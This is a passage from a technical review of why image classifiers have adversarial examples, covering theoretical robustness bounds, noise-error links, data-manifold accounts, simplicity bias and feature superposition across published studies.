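where Φ⁻¹ again converts a probability into standard deviations on a bell curve. Fewer errors buy very little distance. In 500 dimensions, doubling the limit from 0.10 to 0.21 requires cutting the error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000. An error rate of 1 in 10 million allows 0.23, not much more than the 0.18 that the team measured.

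The team also trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with 29 million parameters, and the distances for all of them were close to the limit. On this task, a network can become much more robust only by making fewer errors.

A model that makes no errors has no adversarial examples, so the theorem does not make them inevitable. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that should classify the two spheres almost perfectly, even under attack, after training on a modest amount of data. It relies on the distance between two random points on the same sphere, which is nearly always √2 times the radius, or 1.41 for the inner sphere and 1.84 for the outer one. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training point fails, because a point on the outer sphere is typically closer to points on the inner sphere (1.64 away) than to other points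 on its own.

### Limits for any classifier

Two other groups proved limits on robustness that hold even for a classifier that makes no errors on unaltered inputs. They make assumptions about the data and count any altered input whose predicted class changes as an adversarial example.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, considered images whose n values lie between 0 and 1, so that each image is a point in an n-dimensional cube. They assumed that no class is too tightly packed. Let U be the highest density of a class, relative to spreading it evenly over the cube. If the classifier assigns at most half the cube to that class, then the share of its images that are either misclassified or within an L2 distance ε of another predicted class is at least

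1 − U · e^(−πε²)/(2πε).

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) corrected the formula to this form. If the class is spread evenly, U is 1, and a change of length 1 is enough for 99.3 percent of the images. This length does not depend on the number of dimensions, although the diagonal of the cube grows with √n and is 55 for a CIFAR-10 image.

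The guarantee depends almost entirely on U. If each of the 3,072 values stayed within half of its range for every image in a class, the class would fit into 1/2³⁰⁷² of the cube, and U would be at least 2³⁰⁷². The formula would then guarantee nothing until ε reached about 26, which is more than the typical distance between two random points in the cube. Even when U is 1, the formula guarantees nothing for the usual L∞ budget of 8/255.

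Shafahi and colleagues also tested whether the number of dimensions matters by itself. They enlarged MNIST digits by repeating each pixel, much as Tanay and Griffin had, and proved that the limit on robustness grows in proportion to the length of the images. Adding pixels alone therefore doesn't make the task inherently less robust. The type of image mattered much more. A CIFAR-10 network was far more vulnerable than a network for digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels, although their inputs have nearly the same number of values (3,072 and 3,136). The researchers attribute this to the greater complexity of photographs, and call the question in their title ill-posed.

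Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, made a different assumption, that a smooth function generates each image from d random numbers drawn from a bell curve. If the image never moves by more than L times the change in those numbers, and no class contains more than half the images, then the share of images within a distance η of another predicted class is at least

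1 − √(π/2) · e^(−(η/L)²/2).

For η = 2L, this is 83 percent. The researchers scaled the images to a typical length of √d, so with L = 1 the change is a fifth of the image's length when d is 100 and a fiftieth when d is 10,000. They also proved that two classifiers that rarely disagree must share many adversarial perturbations, which offers another explanation for transfer.

One estimate of the limit for CIFAR-10 used an image generator that takes 100 random numbers as input. By this estimate, a quarter of the images must have an adversarial perturbation no longer than 10 percent of the image's length, whatever the classifier. But an ordinary network failed on a quarter of the images with perturbations of 0.02 percent, and an adversarially trained one with perturbations of 0.2 percent. A classifier could be 50 times as robust as the adversarially trained network without exceeding the limit,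 so the limit cannot explain that network's weakness.

### Errors under random noise

Researchers don't know the true distribution of photographs, but they do know the distribution of any noise they add. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) used the known noise distribution to apply the geometry to real images.

If a linear classifier labels an image correctly but mislabels 1 percent of copies with random noise, the image must lie close to the decision boundary. When the noise in each colour value has a standard deviation of 0.1, a noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is typically 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.54, away from the original. The boundary is only 2.33 × 0.1, or 0.23, away. An error rate of 1 percent under strong noise therefore implies an adversarial example more than 20 times closer to the original than a typical noisy copy.

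Neural networks are not linear, but on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet most of the distances that PGD found were close to this prediction. In one test on a photograph of a panda, noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 caused an ImageNet network to label the image "miniature poodle" 0.1 percent of the time. The linear rule predicts such an error at a distance of 0.25, and PGD found one at 0.19. An untargeted attack found a different error, "indri", at only 0.024, so the nearest error of any kind can be much closer than the distance predicted from one class's error rate.

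Ford and colleagues also used a theorem that holds for any model. If the error rate on noisy copies of an image is μ, then at least half of those copies lie within σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) of an error, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Five networks came close to this limit. The theorem requires no assumptions about natural images, but it bounds distances from the noisy copies, not from the original image.

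Researchers can also use the link with noise as a simple check on defences. Several published defences that had only hidden the gradient did not improve accuracy under noise, whereas adversarial training did. However, an adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small perturbations better but was no more accurate on noisy digits, and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy at the strongest contrast reduction from about 85 to 55 percent.

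This account fits well with the linear explanation, but it does not explain why people have little trouble with noise that makes networks fail. Training on noisy images does not remove this difference. A CIFAR-10 network trained this way correctly classified 99.9 percent of noisy training images but only 77.5 percent of test images with the same noise.

### Do real images fit the theory?

People see the same thousands of pixel values as the network, and they also misclassify some CIFAR-10 images without any attack. If the distance to the nearest error depended only on the error rate and the number of dimensions, people would be about as easy to fool as a network of similar accuracy, but perturbations of the usual size hardly affect them. Fawzi and colleagues note that their own theorem also applies to human vision. They conclude that if people really resist small perturbations, no smooth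 function of very many random numbers can describe natural images.

Real images also vary far more in some directions than in others, unlike points on a sphere. Gilmer and colleagues showed how much this matters by drawing flat boundaries through the MNIST digits and treating everything on the far side as an error:

| Errors on MNIST | Share of digits | Average distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|---|
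| Beyond a boundary across the direction of greatest variation | 1% | 6.59 |
| Beyond a boundary across a direction of little variation | 0.01% | 0.084 |
| Made by an ordinary convolutional network | 0.7% | 1.3 |

The second boundary cuts off a hundredth as many digits as the first but is nearly 80 times closer to a typical digit. The position of the errors therefore matters far more than their number, as the boundary-tilting account would predict. A network as accurate as the convolutional one could in principle be about five times as robust.

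Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, turned this idea into a general method. They looked for a region that contains a given share of a dataset's images, such as 1 percent, and has as few other images as possible within a distance ε. For L∞ perturbations, they built the region from everything outside a set of boxes. They proved that the estimate approaches the true concentration as the number of images and boxes grows. On image benchmarks including MNIST and CIFAR-10, the best robust networks of the time mostly did much worse than the estimated concentration allowed. They concluded that concentration of measure cannot be the only reason for adversarial examples.

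The gap does not prove that much better networks can be trained. Mahloujifar and colleagues note that it might be infeasible to train a classifier whose errors all fall in the best region. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) adds that the method ignores the labels, so the best region could consist of images that no sensible classifier would get wrong. It is therefore unsurprising that real networks fall short of the limit.

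### On and off the data manifold

If natural images fill only a thin region, called the data manifold, a network's errors may lie just outside it. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel proposed such an account in 2021 in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*. The manifold is like a sheet of paper hanging in a room, with each natural image a point on the sheet. In their account, the boundary between cats and dogs moves close to the paper early in training and runs along it. Later in training, the boundary develops shallow dimples, so that it passes just in front of each cat and just behind each dog.

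Every image is then very close to the boundary, and the shortest way across is almost at right angles to the sheet. Natural images don't vary in that direction, which would explain why the perturbation is small and looks like noise. In boundary tilting, by contrast, the boundary crosses the sheet at a shallow angle instead of following it. If the dimpled account is right, an attack confined to the sheet should also need a larger change, because it has to move the image all the way from the cats to the dogs.

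Some errors do lie on the manifold, though. All those found on the two spheres did, because the attack never left the sphere. Stutz, Hein and Schiele also found on-manifold errors for images in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2019). They knew the manifold exactly for their artificial pictures of letters, and used image generators to approximate it for other data. Ordinary attacks left the manifold, but attacks restricted to it also succeeded.

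Stutz and colleagues regard the errors on the manifold as ordinary failures to generalise, which more training data should reduce. Salvatore and colleagues cite the Stutz finding as proof that leaving the manifold cannot be the full explanation. The finding is compatible with dimples as an explanation of ordinary attacks, since those attacks did leave the manifold.

### The same pictures at four sizes

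MNIST and ImageNet pictures differ in both subject and size. To separate the two, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank the same images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels on each side. They used three sets of images: 15 kinds of vegetable seed, 30 kinds of food, and pictures from ten AI image generators, for which the task was to name the generator. They trained four network designs on each set at each size, once normally and once with each of three defences, for a total of 192 networks.

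For each network, they measured the mean squared change per colour value needed to fool it on 90 percent of the images it had classified correctly. For the most robust network at each size, the table gives the square root of that figure, which is a typical change per value.

| Pictures | 64 × 64 | 400 × 400 | Fall in the mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 6.6/255 | 1.7/255 | 15 times |
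| Food | 4.5/255 | 1.9/255 | 6 times |
| AI-generated pictures | 2.2/255 | 0.45/255 | over 20 times |

The larger pictures have 39 times as many values. The mean squared change would fall by a factor of 39 if a change of constant total length were enough at any size, as in Shafahi and colleagues' formula for evenly spread images, and would not need to fall at all if only the scale mattered, as with the enlarged digits. The results lie between these two cases.

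Yet the theorems do not apply to these pictures. The team calculated the volume of the smallest box that would fit around each class, aligned with the directions in which the class varies most. For the seeds, the geometric mean of the box's sides fell from 0.45 at 32 × 32 pixels to 0.05 at 96 × 96. This estimate is rough because the team had too few pictures to fill the box and had to generate altered copies. But with classes packed so tightly, Shafahi and colleagues' formula gives a value below zero for changes of the size that fooled the networks.

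According to Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, Pal and colleagues proved in 2023 that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is confined to a volume that shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. If the classes are also far enough apart, a robust classifier does exist, but nobody knows how to check that separation for photographs.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore leave open whether the trend comes from the geometry, the data or the networks. One of their designs narrows this down a little, because it resized every picture to 224 × 224 pixels before passing it to a CLIP encoder, so the encoder's input stayed the same size. Without a defence, the mean squared change needed on the seeds still fell tenfold. More pixels give the attacker more values to alter, but they also preserve fine detail that smaller pictures lack, and networks may learn non-robust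 features from that detail. The fall was steepest for the AI-generated pictures, where the researchers think the networks depend on weaker cues.

### How many dimensions a class fills

Salvatore and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to one class, rather than to the number of pixels or the natural images. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold. For "cat", it contains every possible image to which the network gives a "cat" probability above 90 percent, regardless of what a person would call it.

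They collected samples by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the probability passed 90 percent. To measure how widely the samples spread, they calculated the variance λ along each principal direction and combined the results into the participation ratio:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

If three directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 3. If the three variances are 4, 1 and 1, the ratio is 36/18, or 2, because one direction has most of the variance.

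The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, but about 10 for natural images of one class. A second method, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave about 20 for the natural images. CLIP showed the same mismatch. Its sets for photographs of ordinary scenes, such as bedrooms, and for a string of meaningless letters had ratios above 135,000 out of 150,528, and the samples looked like noise.

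A simple model links this ratio to adversarial examples. Suppose a class fills an ellipsoid with d dimensions and an effective radius R, placed at random in a cube with D dimensions. The average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is then approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)².

The squared difference between two random values from 0 to 1 averages 1/6, and the first term adds this up over every direction in which the ellipsoid has no extent. For D = 3,072, this term is 510 when d is 10, but only 2 when d is 3,060. The second term is the remaining distance in the ellipsoid's own directions, and is zero if the ellipsoid is large enough. In simulations, the squared distance fell from about 500 for ellipsoids of few dimensions to about 50 for those that extended in every direction. A squared distance of 50 is a length of about 7, four times the longest change that a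 budget of 8/255 allows. The model therefore explains the trend but not the size of adversarial perturbations.

The trend appeared in 18 real CIFAR-10 networks, most of them from the RobustBench leaderboard. The ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, and confident sets with lower ratios were further from random noise. Even the most robust networks had an average ratio of about 250. In a network with 71 percent robust accuracy, the ratios for deer, dogs and horses were between 80 and 140, and some samples of these classes were recognisable as those animals.

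The measure depends on where the samples start. Random noise varies equally in all 3,072 directions. If a slight change is enough to make a network confidently classify noise as "cat", the samples keep nearly all of that variation, and the ratio is high whatever the rest of the set looks like. The team repeated the distance measurements from natural images and found slightly shorter distances that rose and fell with those from noise. This supports using noise to measure distance, but does not test the dimension count.

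A network's probabilities change continuously, so an image with a "cat" probability above 90 percent can normally move a little in any direction and stay above 90 percent. The set of such images therefore has all 3,072 dimensions in the strict sense, even in a robust network, and the ratio measures only how evenly the samples spread. A set that has all the dimensions of its space also doesn't have to be close to every point in that space. In the earlier two-dimensional example, an upright boundary between cats and dogs gives each class half the plane, but every cat is still a distance of 1 from the boundary.

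The correlation across 18 networks does not establish that a lower ratio makes a network robust. Adversarial training could lower the ratio and increase robustness separately, or robustness could itself lower the ratio, since a network that resists small changes will not classify slightly altered noise as a cat. None of the networks had been trained to reduce the ratio, so a more direct test of the explanation would be to train one to do that without any attacks and then measure its robust accuracy.

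## Networks that rely on one feature, and networks that crowd many together

Most networks are far less robust than the estimated geometric limits allow, which suggests that what they learn is part of the cause. In one account, training makes a network depend on one simple feature and neglect others that would make it harder to fool. In another, a network stores more features than it has room for, and an attacker can disturb one feature through the others.

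### One simple feature among many

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built data in which several features each predict the label perfectly but differ in complexity. They defined a feature's complexity as the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify the data as accurately as possible using that feature alone.

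The simplest feature is linear. One class has values from 0.1 to 1 and the other from −1 to −0.1, so a single threshold separates them. In a "slab" feature, the two classes alternate along the line. With three slabs, one class has values near 0 and the other has values near −1 or 1, so separating them takes two thresholds. With five slabs, it takes four.

Their main dataset has one linear feature and 49 five-slab features. A second has one five-slab feature and 49 seven-slab features. A third consists of pictures that each show a handwritten 0 above a CIFAR-10 car in one class, and a handwritten 1 above a CIFAR-10 truck in the other.

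To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers shuffled a feature's values among the test examples, which removed its relation to the label. Shuffling the simplest feature reduced the network's ability to separate the classes to chance, while shuffling all the complex features hardly changed its outputs. This held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks on the slab data. A fully connected network with 2,000 hidden units still used only the simplest feature when there were 249 complex ones. Four large image classifiers used only the digit in the composite pictures.

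The networks could learn the complex features. Without the linear feature, the same networks reached 100 percent accuracy using the slabs, and without the digits, GoogLeNet told cars from trucks with 95.4 percent accuracy.

Shah and colleagues also proved a theorem for networks with one hidden layer and data with one linear feature, one three-slab feature and many coordinates of pure noise. After a few training steps, such a network classifies almost all new examples correctly. Its weights on the linear feature are roughly √d times as large as those on the slab feature, where d is the number of inputs, and the slab weights have barely moved from their random starting values. The theorem covers very wide networks too, so a lack of capacity does not explain why the network relies on the linear feature.

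### What the neglected features would add

Suppose each of 50 features is +1 in one class and −1 in the other. A network that uses only the first feature changes its answer when that value crosses zero, so an L2 change of 1 is enough. A network that adds up all 50 features changes its answer only when the total crosses zero. The smallest change that does this moves every value by 1 toward zero, and its L2 length is √50, or about 7.1.

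This advantage depends on the norm. Under L∞, both networks fail at a change of 1, so relying on one feature makes a network less robust only if that feature is weaker than the rest. If its values are only +0.1 and −0.1, a change of 0.1 makes the first network misclassify under either norm. The theorem covers this case, since the network relies on the linear feature even when the two classes are much closer together along it than along the slab feature.

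Shah and colleagues computed universal perturbations for the trained networks. As this account predicts, 99.6 percent of the L2 budget went to the linear feature in the main dataset, and 99.3 percent went to the digit in the composite pictures. On the slab data, the perturbations were nearly the same for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, which offers another explanation for why attacks transfer between networks.

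This differs from ordinary overfitting. Tanay and Griffin's classifier tilted when they forced it to fit noise, whereas these networks use a predictive feature and classify new examples correctly. Training on more examples of the same kind would still favor that feature.

Test accuracy fell only when the researchers made the simple feature unreliable, so that it predicted 95 percent of the labels while every seven-slab feature still predicted all of them. The networks then classified 94 to 95 percent of the test examples correctly, although 100 percent was possible. They got more than 98 percent of the training examples right, presumably because they had memorised many of the exceptions.

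Adversarially trained networks combined several simple features, which increased the distance to the decision boundary somewhat, but they still ignored all the complex ones.

### How one feature starves another

Gradient starvation may explain why some networks rely on one feature. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term for the way frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) extended the idea to strong and weak features.

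With cross-entropy loss, an example's gradient is proportional to the probability the network gives the wrong class. In a two-class model, this probability starts at 50 percent and falls to 0.7 percent once one feature has raised the correct class's logit to 5 above the other. The example's gradient is then about 75 times smaller for every weight, including those the network would have used to learn a second feature.

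Pezeshki and colleagues proved for a simplified, linearised network that strengthening the stronger of two linked features lowers the network's final response to the weaker one. They also showed the effect with points arranged in two interlocking crescents, on which a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they moved the crescents slightly apart, so that a straight line could just separate them, the network learned an almost straight boundary very close to the points. Longer training, dropout and other common remedies made no difference.

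Their remedy, spectral decoupling, penalises large logits instead of large weights. On CIFAR-10 it left ordinary accuracy at about 93 percent and raised accuracy under PGD from 30.1 to 67.7 percent. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under attack rose from 14.3 to 24.9 percent.

These gains are weak evidence of robustness. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks score close to zero under a strong attack at the usual budget, so the 30.1 percent suggests that the test was mild. Penalising the logits may also change the gradients that PGD follows, and the researchers did not report a gradient-free attack.

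A test with coloured digits supports the mechanism more directly. Colour predicted the label better than shape did in training, but the researchers reversed the link between colour and label for testing. Ordinary training gave 23.7 percent accuracy and spectral decoupling gave 68.4 percent. The network trained with spectral decoupling had still learned colour, but had also learned shape. The researchers used the test conditions to choose the strength of the penalty, so the 68.4 percent figure shows what the method can do with that guidance.

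### Proofs that training can miss a robust network

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proves that gradient training can produce a fragile network even when a robust one exists. The proof concerns two-layer networks and training examples that are nearly at right angles to one another, each with d coordinates and a length of √d.

A robust network is easy to construct with one hidden unit per training example, where each unit responds only near its own example. Changing this network's answer takes a perturbation whose length is proportional to √d. But Vardi and colleagues proved that gradient descent with infinitely small steps, once it fits the data, tends towards a different kind of network. An attacker can fool that network with a perturbation made by adding up the training examples of one class, subtracting those of the other and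 scaling down the result. Adding or subtracting the same perturbation changes the answer for every training example. With m examples and balanced classes, the perturbation's length is on the order of √(d/m).

The proof requires fewer examples than input dimensions and covers only the training examples. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) removed both restrictions for data that form k clusters in nearly perpendicular directions. It proved that the trained network classifies almost all new examples correctly, but that a perturbation on the order of √(d/k), where d is the number of input dimensions, changes nearly all its answers. With 100 clusters, this is on the order of a tenth of the size that a robust network would withstand.

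Both results hold for networks of any width. Bubeck and Sellke had shown that a network may need many parameters to be robust, but these proofs show that having them does not guarantee that training will find a robust solution.

The proofs seem to contradict the slab experiments. Frei and colleagues describe the trained network as fragile because it responds to the directions of all k clusters at once, while the robust network responds to only one cluster's direction near any given example. But in the slab data, using more features makes a network more robust.

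The difference lies in the data. Every slab example contains all the features, so each feature adds evidence for the right answer. An example from one cluster contains almost nothing of the other k − 1 directions, so they add no evidence but give the attacker more ways to change the result. More features therefore make a network safer only if they are present in the input and support the decision.

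### Photographs instead of constructed features

One objection is that all these data are artificial. Nobody has shown that photographs contain one perfect, simple feature alongside many complex ones, and Shah and colleagues offer their conclusions about other data only as conjecture. Perturbations of photographs also look like many faint changes spread over the picture rather than an attack on one feature.

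Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, answered part of the objection. Two of them had worked on the slab data. They replaced hand-built features with a general test that splits each input into two parts, its components along a few chosen directions and everything else. A network shows simplicity bias if two conditions hold:

- Replacing "everything else" with that of another input hardly changes the network's output.
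- A new network trained only on "everything else" is still accurate.

Networks with one hidden layer met both conditions on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, and on pictures of land and water birds. Morwani and colleagues also proved a more general theorem. An infinitely wide network with one hidden layer ends up using only the linearly separable feature if the features are independent within each class, exactly one of them is linearly separable with a wide enough gap, and some further technical conditions hold.

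The test also weakens the point about faint, spread-out changes, because a single direction in the input can combine every pixel. But the test does not show that neglected features cause adversarial examples in photographs. When Morwani and colleagues trained more networks on the neglected directions and combined them with the first, the ensemble became more robust to random noise, which is much easier to withstand than an attack.

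### Three features in two dimensions

In the second account, a network represents more features than a layer has dimensions. A layer with 512 values has room for only 512 directions at right angles. ResNet-18 must distinguish 1,000 ImageNet classes from a layer of that size, so its class directions have to overlap. Elhage and colleagues studied this arrangement, called superposition, in small networks in 2022 and suggested a link with adversarial examples. Superposition normally does little harm because most features are absent from most inputs, so few interfere at once.

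A small example shows what an attacker can do. Suppose a network stores evidence for three classes in two dimensions, using the directions

cat: (1, 0)  dog: (0, 1)  truck: (−0.71, 0.71).

It multiplies each direction by the evidence for that class and adds up the results. To score a class, it multiplies the total by that class's direction, coordinate by coordinate, and adds the two products. The attacker changes only the evidence for "truck":

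| | Cat | Dog | Truck | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence in the original | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 | Cat |
| Network's scores | 1.00 | 0.80 | −0.14 | Cat |
| Evidence after the attack | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 | Cat |
| Network's scores | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.06 | Dog |

The evidence still favours "cat", but the network now outputs "dog" because the truck direction points away from "cat" and towards "dog". If the truck direction were (0.71, 0.71), more truck evidence would raise the cat and dog scores equally and could not reverse their order. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar pair of arrangements to show that the number of dimensions alone does not determine which attack works.

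With many features, small overlaps add up. If 100 features each overlap a target feature by 0.1 and an attacker raises each of them by 0.1, the target's reading rises by 1. Raising only the target feature by 0.1 would raise the reading by 0.1. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation also adds up many small changes, but here the overlaps determine which changes reinforce each other.

### Changing the amount of overlap

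Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 values and reconstruct them. They controlled superposition by varying how often features appeared in the data. When every input contained every feature, the networks stored few features, and as features became rarer, the networks stored more. The attack aimed to worsen the reconstruction by changing the input by 10 percent of its average length.

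Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, with a correlation of about 0.99 for an attack aimed at one output feature at a time. For the standard gradient attack, vulnerability dropped temporarily where the networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, so the arrangement of features mattered as well as their number.

Making features rarer also changes the inputs, which complicates the comparison. Gorton and Lewis therefore also tested adversarial training while keeping the rarity of the features fixed. This training lowered both vulnerability and superposition, and the ordinary networks had about twice as much overlap between features as the adversarially trained ones. But the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their level of superposition predicted, so reduced superposition cannot fully explain their robustness.

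Stevinson and colleagues designed a test in which each input contains evidence for several classes, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. They could therefore recalculate the correct class after every attack and count only attacks that fooled the network without changing that class. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempts succeeded.

With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded and followed the predicted pattern. The cosine similarity between PGD's perturbations and the best perturbation calculated from the overlaps was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Robust accuracy was 11.1 percent for networks with 8 classes in 2 dimensions and 87.2 percent for those with 10 classes in 5 dimensions. The numbers of classes are similar, so the difference comes mainly from the number of dimensions.

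The same experiments measured how often attacks transferred between separately trained networks. When evidence for different classes appeared independently, the networks arranged their directions differently, and only 5 percent of attacks transferred. Pairing the classes raised this to 33 percent. When neighbouring classes in a fixed circular order tended to appear together, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98 percent of attacks transferred.

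### Overlap in image classifiers

These results establish that superposition can cause adversarial examples, but whether it causes most of those in image classifiers is much less certain. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the final one and varied its width. They used the overlaps to predict how an attack from one class to another would affect the scores of the other eight classes, then compared their predictions with the actual effects.

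| Width of the narrow layer | Average overlap between classes | Correlation of predicted and actual side effects | Unaltered images | Attacked at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The side effects fit the account well when the layer is narrow. The researchers read the last column as evidence that vulnerability does not come only from a lack of capacity, since accuracy under blur, noise and other common corruptions improved with width while accuracy under attack did not. But the column is also evidence against overlap between classes as the main cause, because the overlap fell by four fifths and the network remained almost as easy to fool. Features in earlier layers may still have overlapped, as the experiment did not control for this.

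Overlap can also arise in networks without a narrow layer. In such networks, stronger weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6. The correlation between predicted and actual side effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders to study ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to reconstruct a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of adversarially trained networks better than that of ordinary ones. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, but activity that varies in fewer ways would also be easier to reconstruct.

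Gorton and Lewis also counted the active features in the last of the network's four stages and found an average of 126 for normal images and 351 for PGD images. This fits the idea that an attack works through many unrelated features. However, FGSM images activated only 128, although FGSM also fools many ordinary networks. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they could not change superposition directly in a real network, so this part of their evidence cannot show that superposition causes the vulnerability.

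### Robust networks with more features

If superposition were the main cause, adversarial training should consistently reduce it. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this prediction. They also used sparse autoencoders, and calculated each feature's share p of the total activity. The effective number of features is then

F = e^H,  where H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …),

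and superposition is F divided by the number of neurons. Four equally active features give an F of 4. If one has 70 percent of the activity and the others 10 percent each, F is 2.6. In a layer with two neurons, superposition is 2 in the first case and 1.3 in the second.

Adversarial training increased the effective number of features to as much as twice its original value in tasks with two classes, but reduced it by up to 60 percent in tasks with ten. Networks with 8 hidden units lost features at every level of difficulty, while those with 512 gained features even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost features and the later ones gained them.

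This can be reconciled with Gorton and Lewis's results, since representing 100 features in 20 values and sorting images into 1,000 ImageNet classes are both demanding tasks, where Bereska and colleagues would expect a reduction. But a network that becomes more robust as its features multiply shows that more superposition does not always mean more vulnerability. Defenders of the account can answer that the arrangement of the features matters more than their number, as both sets of toy experiments indicate. That is plausible, but then counting features cannot test the account. Researchers would have to measure which features overlap and predict the attacks from that.

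### Telling the two accounts apart

The two accounts are compatible in principle, because a network could crowd many features together and still base most decisions on one of them. As explanations of the same adversarial example, however, they lead to different predictions:

| Experiment | If reliance on one feature is the cause | If overlap is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Widen every layer without changing the training method | Robustness hardly changes | Robustness improves if the overlap shrinks |
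| Make the network learn more useful features at the same width | Robustness improves | Robustness falls if the overlap grows |
| Trace an attack inside the network | It mainly changes the feature that decides the answer | It changes many unrelated features |
| Attack two networks that use the same features but arrange them differently | The attack transfers | The attack often fails to transfer |

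The second experiment is the most informative, because the accounts predict opposite results. Researchers could run it using spectral decoupling. They would train networks of the same width with and without the penalty, check by shuffling that the penalty made them use more features, and measure the overlap and the robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Stevinson and colleagues have already found suitable networks for the fourth experiment. When they adapted a vision transformer trained on ImageNet to CIFAR-10, the order of the class directions differed in each run. If attacks transfer between those networks as well as they do between networks with matching arrangements, overlap between classes in the final layer cannot explain the transfer.
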